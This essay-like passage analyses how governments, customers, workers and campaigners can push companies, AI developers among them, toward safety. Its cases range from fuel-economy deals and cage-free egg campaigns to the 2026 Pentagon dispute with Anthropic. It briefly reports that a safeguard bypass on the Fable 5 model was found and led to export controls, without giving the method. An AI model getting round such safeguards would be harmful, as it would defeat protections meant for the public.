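Philip Morris said in an open letter to legislators that it wanted its business to be more predictable. That may also have been true, since a company facing many lawsuits has reason to want clear rules. In 2001 it had supported weaker bills, which public health groups opposed because of their loopholes. Many of those groups supported the later bill, so Philip Morris accepted more regulation than it had first wanted. But Congress also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring companies to remove all the nicotine, so the law could not end the company's main business.

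### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists disapproved of drinking, so they supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money to spend on politics.

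Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont and the environmentalists as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Such a coalition can get a law passed that neither side could get passed alone. But the commercial side may write the details to suit itself, and its moral allies may be reluctant to criticise a law they fought for. Someone judging a company's support for an AI law should therefore look at the law's exemptions and starting dates as well as its purpose.

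### The 2009 fuel-economy deal

Carmakers had spent years fighting California's attempt to set its own greenhouse gas standards. By 2009 President Obama was willing to allow those standards, and 13 other states and the District of Columbia were ready to adopt them. Companies might have faced three overlapping sets of rules, from California and two federal agencies, as Obama explained in Black Enterprise's *Obama on the Record*.

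In May 2009 ten carmakers accepted a national standard averaging 35.5 miles per gallon in 2016, roughly four years sooner than existing law required. California agreed to accept cars that met the national standard, and the industry agreed to drop its lawsuits. The deal added about $600 to the production cost of each vehicle, compared with existing law, according to Just Auto's *Obama announces new fuel economy and emissions standards*. In return, carmakers got one set of rules and more time to meet them.

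Federal rescue money must have influenced General Motors and Chrysler. Chrysler was already bankrupt when Obama announced the deal, and General Motors filed for bankruptcy less than two weeks later. But at least eight of the ten companies had not taken a federal bailout, so the threat of separate state rules better explains their support. *The Obama Administration's National Auto Policy* (Freeman, 2011) also points to exhaustion after thirty years of conflict and a Supreme Court decision on greenhouse gases.

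The industry's support did not last once the threat changed. When the first Trump administration tried to weaken later standards and take away California's powers, five carmakers reached their own agreement with California, according to Courthouse News' *California Finalizes Deal With Five Automakers to Reduce Emissions*. Others, including General Motors and Toyota, sided with Trump in court. The 2009 deal had left open whether federal law overrode California's standards, so the dispute returned.

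### Were the rules as expensive as people feared?

A company may also drop its opposition if it learns that a rule will cost less than it expected. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the forecast and actual costs of 28 rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

Innovation was one reason some rules cost less to follow than forecast. Early forecasts of the cost of replacing CFCs were too high partly because nobody expected one of the substitutes to work in refrigeration. By the early 1990s, most new American cars used that substitute in their air conditioners. In another case, officials expected a limit on a chemical in beef to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers found ways to avoid this and destroyed three.

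But some rules cost less than forecast because they achieved less. Steel companies spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule about fumes from coke ovens, mainly because many didn't fully comply. Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts by the EPA and the workplace safety agency of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as too high. Forecasts were more consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits.

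These were government forecasts, so the counts don't show how much companies exaggerate. In an earlier version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) mention older research in which industry's overestimates were somewhat larger than the EPA's. They also warn that a rule can turn out cheap because opponents delayed it, giving companies time to find cheaper methods. An AI developer's claim that a rule would be ruinous therefore deserves scepticism, but a rule that takes effect next month may cost much more than it would if it took effect in three years.

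### Could a government change AI developers' interests?

The car deal would be the easiest of the three cases to copy. AI companies already want one federal law instead of many state ones, and the original FRONTIER Act offered them relief from new state rules in exchange for federal duties. States could suspend some AI rules for a fixed number of years, just as California agreed to defer to the national car standard only through 2016.

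A government can also write rules that favour companies with better safety practices. If banks and hospitals could buy only models that had passed a demanding security test, a developer that had already invested in security would take customers from one that hadn't, so it might lobby for the test. But a test that only the largest company could pass would protect that company from competition, and officials would depend on the company for advice about what was practical.

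In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue that regulation is most stable when the regulated companies benefit and the costs are spread thinly. Most AI safety rules instead impose costs on a few developers and spread the benefits across the public. Oye and Maxwell suggest compensating companies in such cases. For AI developers, that could mean paying part of the cost of outside testing or giving them access to government computers for safety research. But paying for work that a developer would have done anyway would waste money, and a promise of compensation could encourage companies to hold out for more.

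DuPont's case is much harder for AI companies to copy. DuPont was a large company with many other products to sell, and the one it gave up no longer earned much, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their frontier models for most of their revenue. The abilities that make those models dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. For example, a model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them.

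Developers have partial substitutes, such as selling a model with its most dangerous abilities restricted, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, or continuing to sell an older model while they test a new one. These help more with misuse by customers than with the risk of losing control of a model inside the company, and they don't replace the revenue that a long slowdown would cost.

Dugoua's findings suggest that governments can act before a substitute is ready, because a modest but binding limit can make companies look for one. But chemists in 1987 already knew which molecules were likely to work, and mainly had to learn how to make them cheaply and use them safely. Nobody has a similar list of designs for an AI system that would be as useful as a frontier model and much safer. A government that wanted AI developers to support strict limits might first have to help pay for research into such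 designs.

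## What can a government do when a company refuses?

A government that can't make safety profitable for a company can still make the company worse off if it refuses. American presidents did this to carmakers in 1942, steel producers in 1962 and banks in 2008, using very different powers and getting very different results.

### Cars, steel and banks

In 1940 and 1941 President Roosevelt wanted carmakers to build aircraft, tanks and guns. They took military orders, but preferred to fill them in new factories, often built at the government's expense, while their existing plants kept making cars. Car sales were booming, and no company wanted to give up its customers while its rivals kept theirs. Officials negotiated production cuts, but the industry still made more than 3 million cars in 1941.

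After the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, officials stopped negotiating. The new War Production Board, which controlled supplies of steel and rubber, ordered an end to civilian car production, and the last cars left the assembly lines in February 1942. The industry then supplied about a fifth of America's war production.

Carmakers lost their civilian market for more than three years. In return, the government guaranteed them a buyer, usually covered their costs plus a fee, and paid for much of the new machinery. General Motors' profit fell by only about a fifth, from roughly $200 million in 1941 to $164 million in 1942. The ban also covered every carmaker, so none lost customers to a rival.

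President Kennedy had much less legal power over steel prices. In early April 1962 his administration helped persuade the steelworkers' union to accept a contract with no rise in hourly pay, expecting the companies to hold their prices steady. On 10 April the chairman of US Steel told Kennedy that the company was raising prices by $6 a ton, about 3.5%. Most other large producers followed the next day.

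No law let Kennedy forbid the price increase, so his administration pressured the steel companies in other ways. Kennedy denounced them at a press conference, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation. FBI agents called reporters before dawn to check what a steel executive had said. The Pentagon began moving orders to producers that hadn't raised prices, and officials telephoned executives at smaller companies to ask them not to raise theirs. On 13 April Inland Steel said it would not raise prices, and Bethlehem and US Steel cancelled their increases the same day.

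The industry produced about 70 million tons a year, so the companies gave up as much as $400 million a year. They got nothing directly in return, although businesses of all kinds received tax relief on new equipment later that year. In April 1963 the steel companies raised many of their prices anyway, and Kennedy let them.

Kennedy needed only a few steel companies to hold their prices, because US Steel couldn't charge $6 a ton more than Inland and keep its customers. With AI safety, a developer that refuses to take precautions gains an advantage over competitors that agree, so a president would have to win over nearly every developer.

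In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to a meeting and told them to sell the government a total of $125 billion in preferred shares. He wanted healthy banks to take part so that investors wouldn't treat the money as a sign of weakness. Richard Kovacevich of Wells Fargo objected that his bank didn't need it. Paulson's notes for the meeting included a warning that regulators would require any bank that didn't like the offer to take the money anyway, and all nine banks signed.

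The banks had to pay a 5% dividend, give the government rights to buy more shares, and accept limits on executives' pay, but they got a federal guarantee on new debt. Most repaid the money within fourteen months. The economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2010 that the plan raised the value of the banks' shares and debt by $130 billion and cost taxpayers between $21 billion and $44 billion. Citigroup's bondholders were among the biggest winners, while JPMorgan's shareholders lost. Most of the banks therefore didn't act against their interests, although JPMorgan may have.

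### The legal levers over AI companies

The government's simplest option is to use its buying power, because it can buy from whichever company it likes. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every AI contract. A company that refuses the clause can lose the sale, but the government cannot legally punish it for criticising officials. The government also needs specific legal authority to stop other companies from dealing with that company.

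The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. It also lets the president collect information from industry, the power Biden used. It is less clear whether a president could use the act to make a developer remove limits from a model. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's usual terms of sale, and a developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. A national emergency also doesn't give a president unlimited power over industry. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

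Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before technology goes to foreigners, including those inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law companies usually use to challenge agencies in court. A company could still argue that a control violated the Constitution or exceeded what Congress authorised. The main limit is that export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a poor legal basis for controlling what an American company sells to Americans.

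The FTC can treat a broken promise as deception if the promise would have mattered to customers. In November 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-assisted weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order. The FTC would have a much easier case against an AI developer that falsely said it had tested a model than against one that broke a vague promise to be responsible. Because the FTC enforces only what a company has said, a developer can protect itself by withdrawing a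 promise before breaking it.

State attorneys general had unusual power over OpenAI because they supervise charities, and a charity controlled the company. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that would have ended the charity's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The two attorneys general allowed the restructuring that October on several conditions. The nonprofit's safety committee kept the power to stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, and OpenAI had to notify the officials of major governance changes.

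OpenAI agreed because it needed the restructuring to go ahead. SoftBank, its largest new investor, could have cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI hadn't finished by the end of 2025. The attorneys general could therefore offer permission to restructure as well as threaten to sue. No other leading developer is in this position, and OpenAI won't need the same permission again. Officials can still sue. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair.

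### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits on military use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

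On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that Claude is too important for the military to go without.

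Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, according to Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

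The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of the Pentagon's own business. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about as much as the company took in every thirteen hours in the third quarter of 2026. But many large companies do some work for the Pentagon, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the ban meant for them. The company told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

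The Justice Department later accepted in court that the ban was narrower and that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, Hegseth's announcement had frightened customers.

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law before her. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

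Lin relied partly on how officials had behaved. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon also told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. This implied that agreeing to the terms would not have spared Anthropic the measures, and a threat gives a company no reason to agree if it expects to be punished either way.

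In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law, and upheld it by 2 to 1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. The law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't cover a contractor that was open about the restrictions it enforced.

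Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon tests each model before using it. Judge Katsas was concerned instead with what Anthropic trains into the model before delivery. The Pentagon has a good argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how to fight a war. But it could have acted on that argument by ending the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

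The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but doesn't bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

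Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though a high estimate helps it in court. It still went public in November at a huge valuation. But in February it could not have known that a judge would suspend most of the measures within a month. It knew the threat and the deadline, and it could see that a rival was willing to take its place. Its refusal is therefore better evidence of a company acting against its interests than any of the pauses in 2026, although Anthropic may also have expected to gain the trust of other customers and its staff.

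OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Amodei told his staff in February that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". If he was right, OpenAI had given the Pentagon what it wanted. If not, the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI much the same limits that it punished Anthropic for, which would support Lin's finding of retaliation.

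### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the government used a different method on Anthropic and got its way in less than three weeks. The company had just released Fable 5, the first public version of a class of models with unusually strong hacking abilities. Its safeguards passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. After Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter on 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5.

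The letter didn't mention American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the rule also covered foreigners inside the United States and the company had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The export control therefore had the effect of a recall. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* calls it the government's most significant intervention in an AI company's operations up to then, and reports that it raised questions about whether export law can be used this way.

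Anthropic said the government had misunderstood the problem, but it negotiated instead of suing. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, but Mythos 5 went only to a vetted group of American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

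Lutnick said the government had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. OpenAI had received no such letter, but it still agreed that month to release GPT-5.6 first to partners the administration had approved.

Anthropic probably gave in because this threat hit its main business at a bad time. It had filed its first confidential papers for a share sale on 1 June. A lawsuit could have kept its newest product off the market for months, whereas ordinary customers could still use Claude during the Pentagon dispute. Commerce's request was also easy to accept, because Anthropic already wanted to prevent misuse of Fable 5. The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours. It is less clear whether the government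 made the model safer, because outsiders can't tell how serious the flaw was or what changed before Fable 5 returned.

### Levers that work in both directions

In June, the Commerce Department pushed Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, less than four months after the Pentagon had tried to make the company remove others. Purchasing and export laws don't require officials to use their powers for safety.

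| Lever | How it can push towards safety | How it can push away from safety | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Buy only from developers that pass safety tests | Exclude those that refuse some military uses | No punishment for criticism |
| Defense Production Act | Require reports of test results, as Biden did | Demand a model without its usage limits, as Hegseth threatened | Unclear power to change a product or its terms |
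| Export controls | Hold back a model with weak safeguards | Threaten a developer to win an unrelated dispute | Covers access by foreigners |
| FTC enforcement | Punish false claims about testing | Attack state AI laws as a cause of deception | Depends on what companies say |
| Charity law | Protect a safety committee's power to stop releases | Approve a restructuring that weakens it | Applies only to charities and companies they control |

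In the Miami Herald, the philosopher Michael Gregory describes a government that rewards whichever company gives up its limits first. The government is deliberately maintaining a trap like the one that kept Larch and Alder racing. He warns that giving such a government more power over AI companies may not protect the public.

His warning is a reason to write the purpose of a power into law, not to deny officials the power. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would limit suspensions to models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A president would find it harder to punish a critic with that power than with a private letter about exports.

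### Informal pressure compared with law

Informal pressure is much faster than passing a law. Kennedy won in three days and the Commerce Department in less than three weeks, while Congress still hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act more than four months after its introduction. In an emergency, a new law might come too late to prevent the harm. But an existing law can work just as fast as informal pressure if it lets an official suspend a model and the company appeal afterwards.

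Informal pressure is usually less fair, because the company can't know in advance what officials will punish. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, the government and the industry had not agreed on how serious a safeguard bypass had to be to justify intervention. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that the export controls might have been unnecessary if they had agreed. Private deals also favour companies with friends in the White House. A written law can favour particular companies too, but rivals can read it before it passes.

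Steel prices stayed down for about a year after Kennedy's campaign. Anthropic's promises to Lutnick may last longer because the Commerce Department could send another letter, but a new president might not care about them. The attorneys general got something more durable from OpenAI because they made it change who could stop a release. Laws aren't permanent either, since Congress can repeal them and officials can stop enforcing them, but both are harder to do quietly than forgetting a promise made in a private meeting.

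Sam Altman called OpenAI's negotiations with the government over GPT-5.6 "very productive", and companies may well prefer such talks to a slow and rigid licensing system. But OpenAI was negotiating just after the Fable 5 suspension, and informal pressure often depends on laws that Congress wrote for another purpose.

### Could the government pay for safety instead?

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that rewards are more realistic than rules while Washington is hostile to regulation. It proposes tax credits for safety research, lower taxes for customers who buy certified models, and prizes for companies that make important safety discoveries. Developers with good safety records would get priority in government purchasing and faster security clearances. These rewards would also help researchers learn which safety measures work, and a later law could require those measures.

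One of Arbel's models is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had money but were spending it on more profitable drugs. Arbel sees the same problem in AI. He writes that OpenAI publicly promised a safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, then gave the team only 1% to 2%. A tax credit could change how a research director divides up staff and computers.

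The credit might have to be very large. The fictional developer described earlier could buy a $2 billion safety measure that would save it at most $0.5 billion a year, so the government would have to cover at least $1.5 billion, or 75%, compared with 50% under the original orphan drug credit. Paying that much would still be worthwhile, because the measure would spare everyone else about $2 billion of expected harm a year.

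Officials would also have to distinguish safety research from ordinary product development, because companies could claim the credit for reliability work that already helps them sell their models. Arbel doubts that companies would bother with elaborate schemes to misuse a modest credit, but claiming it for reliability work wouldn't require an elaborate scheme.

The customer credit has a similar weakness. Arbel suggests a 10% tax reduction as an example. If half of Anthropic's sales qualified, the credit would cost the Treasury more than $3 billion a year at the company's third-quarter sales pace, while certification might cost Anthropic only $50 million. If every leading developer earned the certificate, the credit would give none of them an advantage over the others.

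Purchasing preferences would be cheaper, since the government is going to buy AI anyway. Developers could probably be persuaded to accept an audit or a security test that costs less than the profit on a federal contract. But if the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic is typical, federal contracts are far too small to cover the cost of a $2 billion measure. Developers would have a stronger incentive to comply if banks, hospitals and state governments adopted the same standard.

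Arbel also points to a federal programme that gives workplaces a flag for good safety management. Participants have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average, but much of the difference is probably a selection effect, because a workplace generally needs a below-average rate to join. His other example, Volvo giving its rivals the three-point seat belt in 1959, is an encouraging sign of what one company might do. But the federal government still had to require belts in new cars nine years later, and most Americans didn't wear them until states made it compulsory in the 1980s.

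Rewards work best for research, testing and other things that a company can add to its product. They work less well for getting a company to hold back a profitable model, because the government would have to match the lost revenue, and the companies with the most dangerous models could demand the most. Roosevelt's officials paid carmakers well to build tanks, but they still had to ban the production of civilian cars.

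## Can workers, customers, insurers and campaigners move a company?

Only a government could have banned civilian cars, but people outside government can withhold things a company needs. Workers can refuse to work, customers can stop paying and insurers can deny cover. Campaigners can't withhold much themselves, so they try to turn a company's customers, staff and investors against it.

### Cage-free eggs

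More than 3,400 companies worldwide have promised to use only cage-free eggs, according to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025). Campaigners won most of these promises by targeting egg buyers rather than farmers. A few supermarkets and restaurant chains buy a large share of all eggs, and they depend on brand names that shoppers recognise.

David Coman-Hidy of the Humane League, one of the campaign groups, told Animal Charity Evaluators that his group would email many companies at once, mention rivals that had already adopted a cage-free policy and ask what each company planned to do. If a company refused, campaigners tried to show it the campaign they had prepared, and many companies gave in at that point, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* The rest faced street protests, undercover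 videos and advertisements around their headquarters. Campaigners took one sector at a time, so that each company could see its competitors giving in. McDonald's made its cage-free promise in September 2015, and by the end of 2016 the 25 largest American grocers had all followed.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the campaigns' main funder, is confident that companies would not have made the promises without the campaigns. But it concedes that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable once the first companies had signed up.

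More than 1,000 of the promises fell due in 2025. By February 2026 companies had kept 64% of all promises due by the end of 2025, compared with 93% of those due by the end of 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* counts 1,147 promises in the earlier group, so companies had apparently kept only about a third of those due in 2025 itself. Some of the unkept promises may just be late, since companies with earlier deadlines have had longer to catch up.

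These figures rely heavily on companies' own reports. A promise counts as kept once the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free, though campaigners sometimes check with a supplier or an auditor. The figures also count companies rather than hens. A reader of Betts (2025), a post announcing an earlier figure, pointed out that this overstates progress if the largest buyers break their promises. Kroger, one of the biggest American grocers, missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

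The share of hens living outside cages is better evidence. In America it is now about 46%, up from 6% in 2015. Laws explain some of that, because ten states have banned cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. But Faunalytics cites a study of 44 countries over 13 years in which, after allowing for such laws, each new promise went with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share, or 3.5 points per hundred promises.

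Companies have been most willing to back out where they face less pressure. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but only 7% in Asia and Oceania, and says it will end its worldwide commitment, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods dropped their policies altogether, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). Campaigners can't sue over any of this. In January the Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of animal groups, published a list of restaurant companies it called "Rotten Eggs", but such a list can hurt only companies that still care what campaigners say.

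Campaigners have had much less success with a more demanding promise, the Better Chicken Commitment. It covers chickens raised for meat and requires more space, humane slaughter, outside checks and slower-growing breeds. Companies had kept only 6% of the promises due by 2025. Farmers resist the breed requirement most because slower-growing birds cost more to raise.

AI campaigners have tried something similar. In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI organised a letter in which 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a prompt safety report. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. A prompt report is a good campaign demand because it is specific, cheap for the company and easy to check. A demand to hold back a profitable model would be costly, more like the Better Chicken Commitment, and customers can't switch frontier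 models as easily as shoppers can choose different eggs.

### A contract that unions could enforce

A contract can still bind a company years after people have stopped paying attention and a campaign has lost its force. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for Western brands. Within weeks, brands including H&M and the owner of Zara signed a five-year accord with two international union federations. The brands accepted independent inspections with published results. They also agreed to help factories find money for repairs and to stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out. If a brand broke the agreement, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the decision.

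Gap and Walmart objected to this legal liability. They and other companies, mostly North American, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety that July. Its members also paid for inspections and dropped dangerous factories, but no union was a party to the agreement.

| | Bangladesh accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, mostly European | 29, mostly North American |
| Who could enforce it | Unions, through arbitration | The Alliance itself |
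| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| First inspections | About 1,100 factories by October 2014, with more than 80,000 hazards | Almost 600 factories by July 2014 |
| Required repairs finished | About 85% by spring 2018 | 93% by the end of 2018 |

The repair rates don't show that the binding agreement worked better, but they are hard to compare. The Alliance's figure is from more than six months later and excludes more than 170 factories that it had dropped, and some factories supplied members of both groups. The economist Laura Boudreau also found that the Alliance could change what factories did. In an experiment with 84 factories, published in 2024, she randomly chose where the Alliance would first enforce a law on worker safety committees. Enforcement improved compliance and had small benefits for safety.

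The contract made a clearer difference when a brand resisted. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration over slow repairs, and both settled. One paid $2.3 million, mostly to repair more than 150 factories. The unions could not take members of the Alliance to arbitration.

Brands gave up more control than money under the accord. Each paid at most $500,000 a year towards running it, and factory owners paid for most of the repairs. The accord protected workers only from the hazards it listed. Its inspectors had not been checking boilers when one exploded in 2017 at a factory it covered, killing 13 people.

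AI developers could sign a similar contract with a group of large customers, who could go to arbitration if a developer skipped an audit. The White House Accord is closer to the Alliance, because no outsider can enforce it.

### Project Maven

Frontier developers should be especially vulnerable to pressure from staff, because their best researchers are hard to replace and could easily find other jobs. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop working on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

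Google had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, tiny beside its parent company's 2017 revenue of $111 billion, but internal emails suggested the work could grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because of its new principles and partly because it lacked some required certifications. The staff therefore probably cost Google revenue, although other companies carried on with Maven.

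Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together. Staff had less power by then. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 it fired about 50 people after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

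### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not yet call for a slowdown.

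The letter soon had 1,171 signatures, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* later put the count at 1,224. Many of the people who run these companies signed, including Dario Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

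In 2018, Google's staff asked the company to give up a contract, but the signatories of this letter asked their employers for nothing and none threatened to leave, so companies could easily agree with it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did agree, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply.

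The signatories also disagreed with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

It is hard to identify anything a company did because of the letter. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer mostly followed incidents with their own models. Amodei's September plan for a slowdown repeated the letter's argument, but he had signed the letter himself. Meta is a better test of whether staff could move a reluctant employer. Its chief scientist signed, yet Mark Zuckerberg still saw no need for companies to slow down together. The signatories had actually asked the US government for help, but the president rejected a slowdown in September.

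The letter may still matter later, because an executive who proposes a joint slowdown now knows that more than a thousand people across the industry, including senior staff at rival companies, take the idea seriously.

### Workers who own shares

Many employees of AI companies own shares, which gives them a reason not to press for anything expensive. Suppose an engineer at Larch, the invented AI developer, has $5 million in shares, and a six-month pause would cut the share price by 10%. Winning the pause would cost her $500,000. Resigning in protest could cost her even more if it meant losing shares she hasn't fully earned yet.

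OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after journalists exposed it.

In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Sam Altman was brought back. They were also waiting for a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many may simply have trusted Altman more than the board, but the episode shows that staff can weaken the people whose job is to restrain a company. OpenAI employees' later objections to Greg Brockman's political donations did have an effect, but this cost the company nothing because he was giving his own money.

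### What customers ask for

Large customers can demand security from their suppliers. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the security chief of JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter urging the bank's suppliers to put security ahead of rushing out new features. That January Anthropic had announced that it was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and it could show the certificate to such buyers. But like the later Responsible Care certificates, it mainly covers how a company manages risk, not how safe its products are.

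Customers will also refuse a product they distrust. Australia and Taiwan banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices in early 2025 because of data security fears. After OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in February 2026, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Within days, OpenAI added clearer limits on surveillance to its contract. In both cases, people were worried about surveillance or data security rather than dangers such as an engineered virus.

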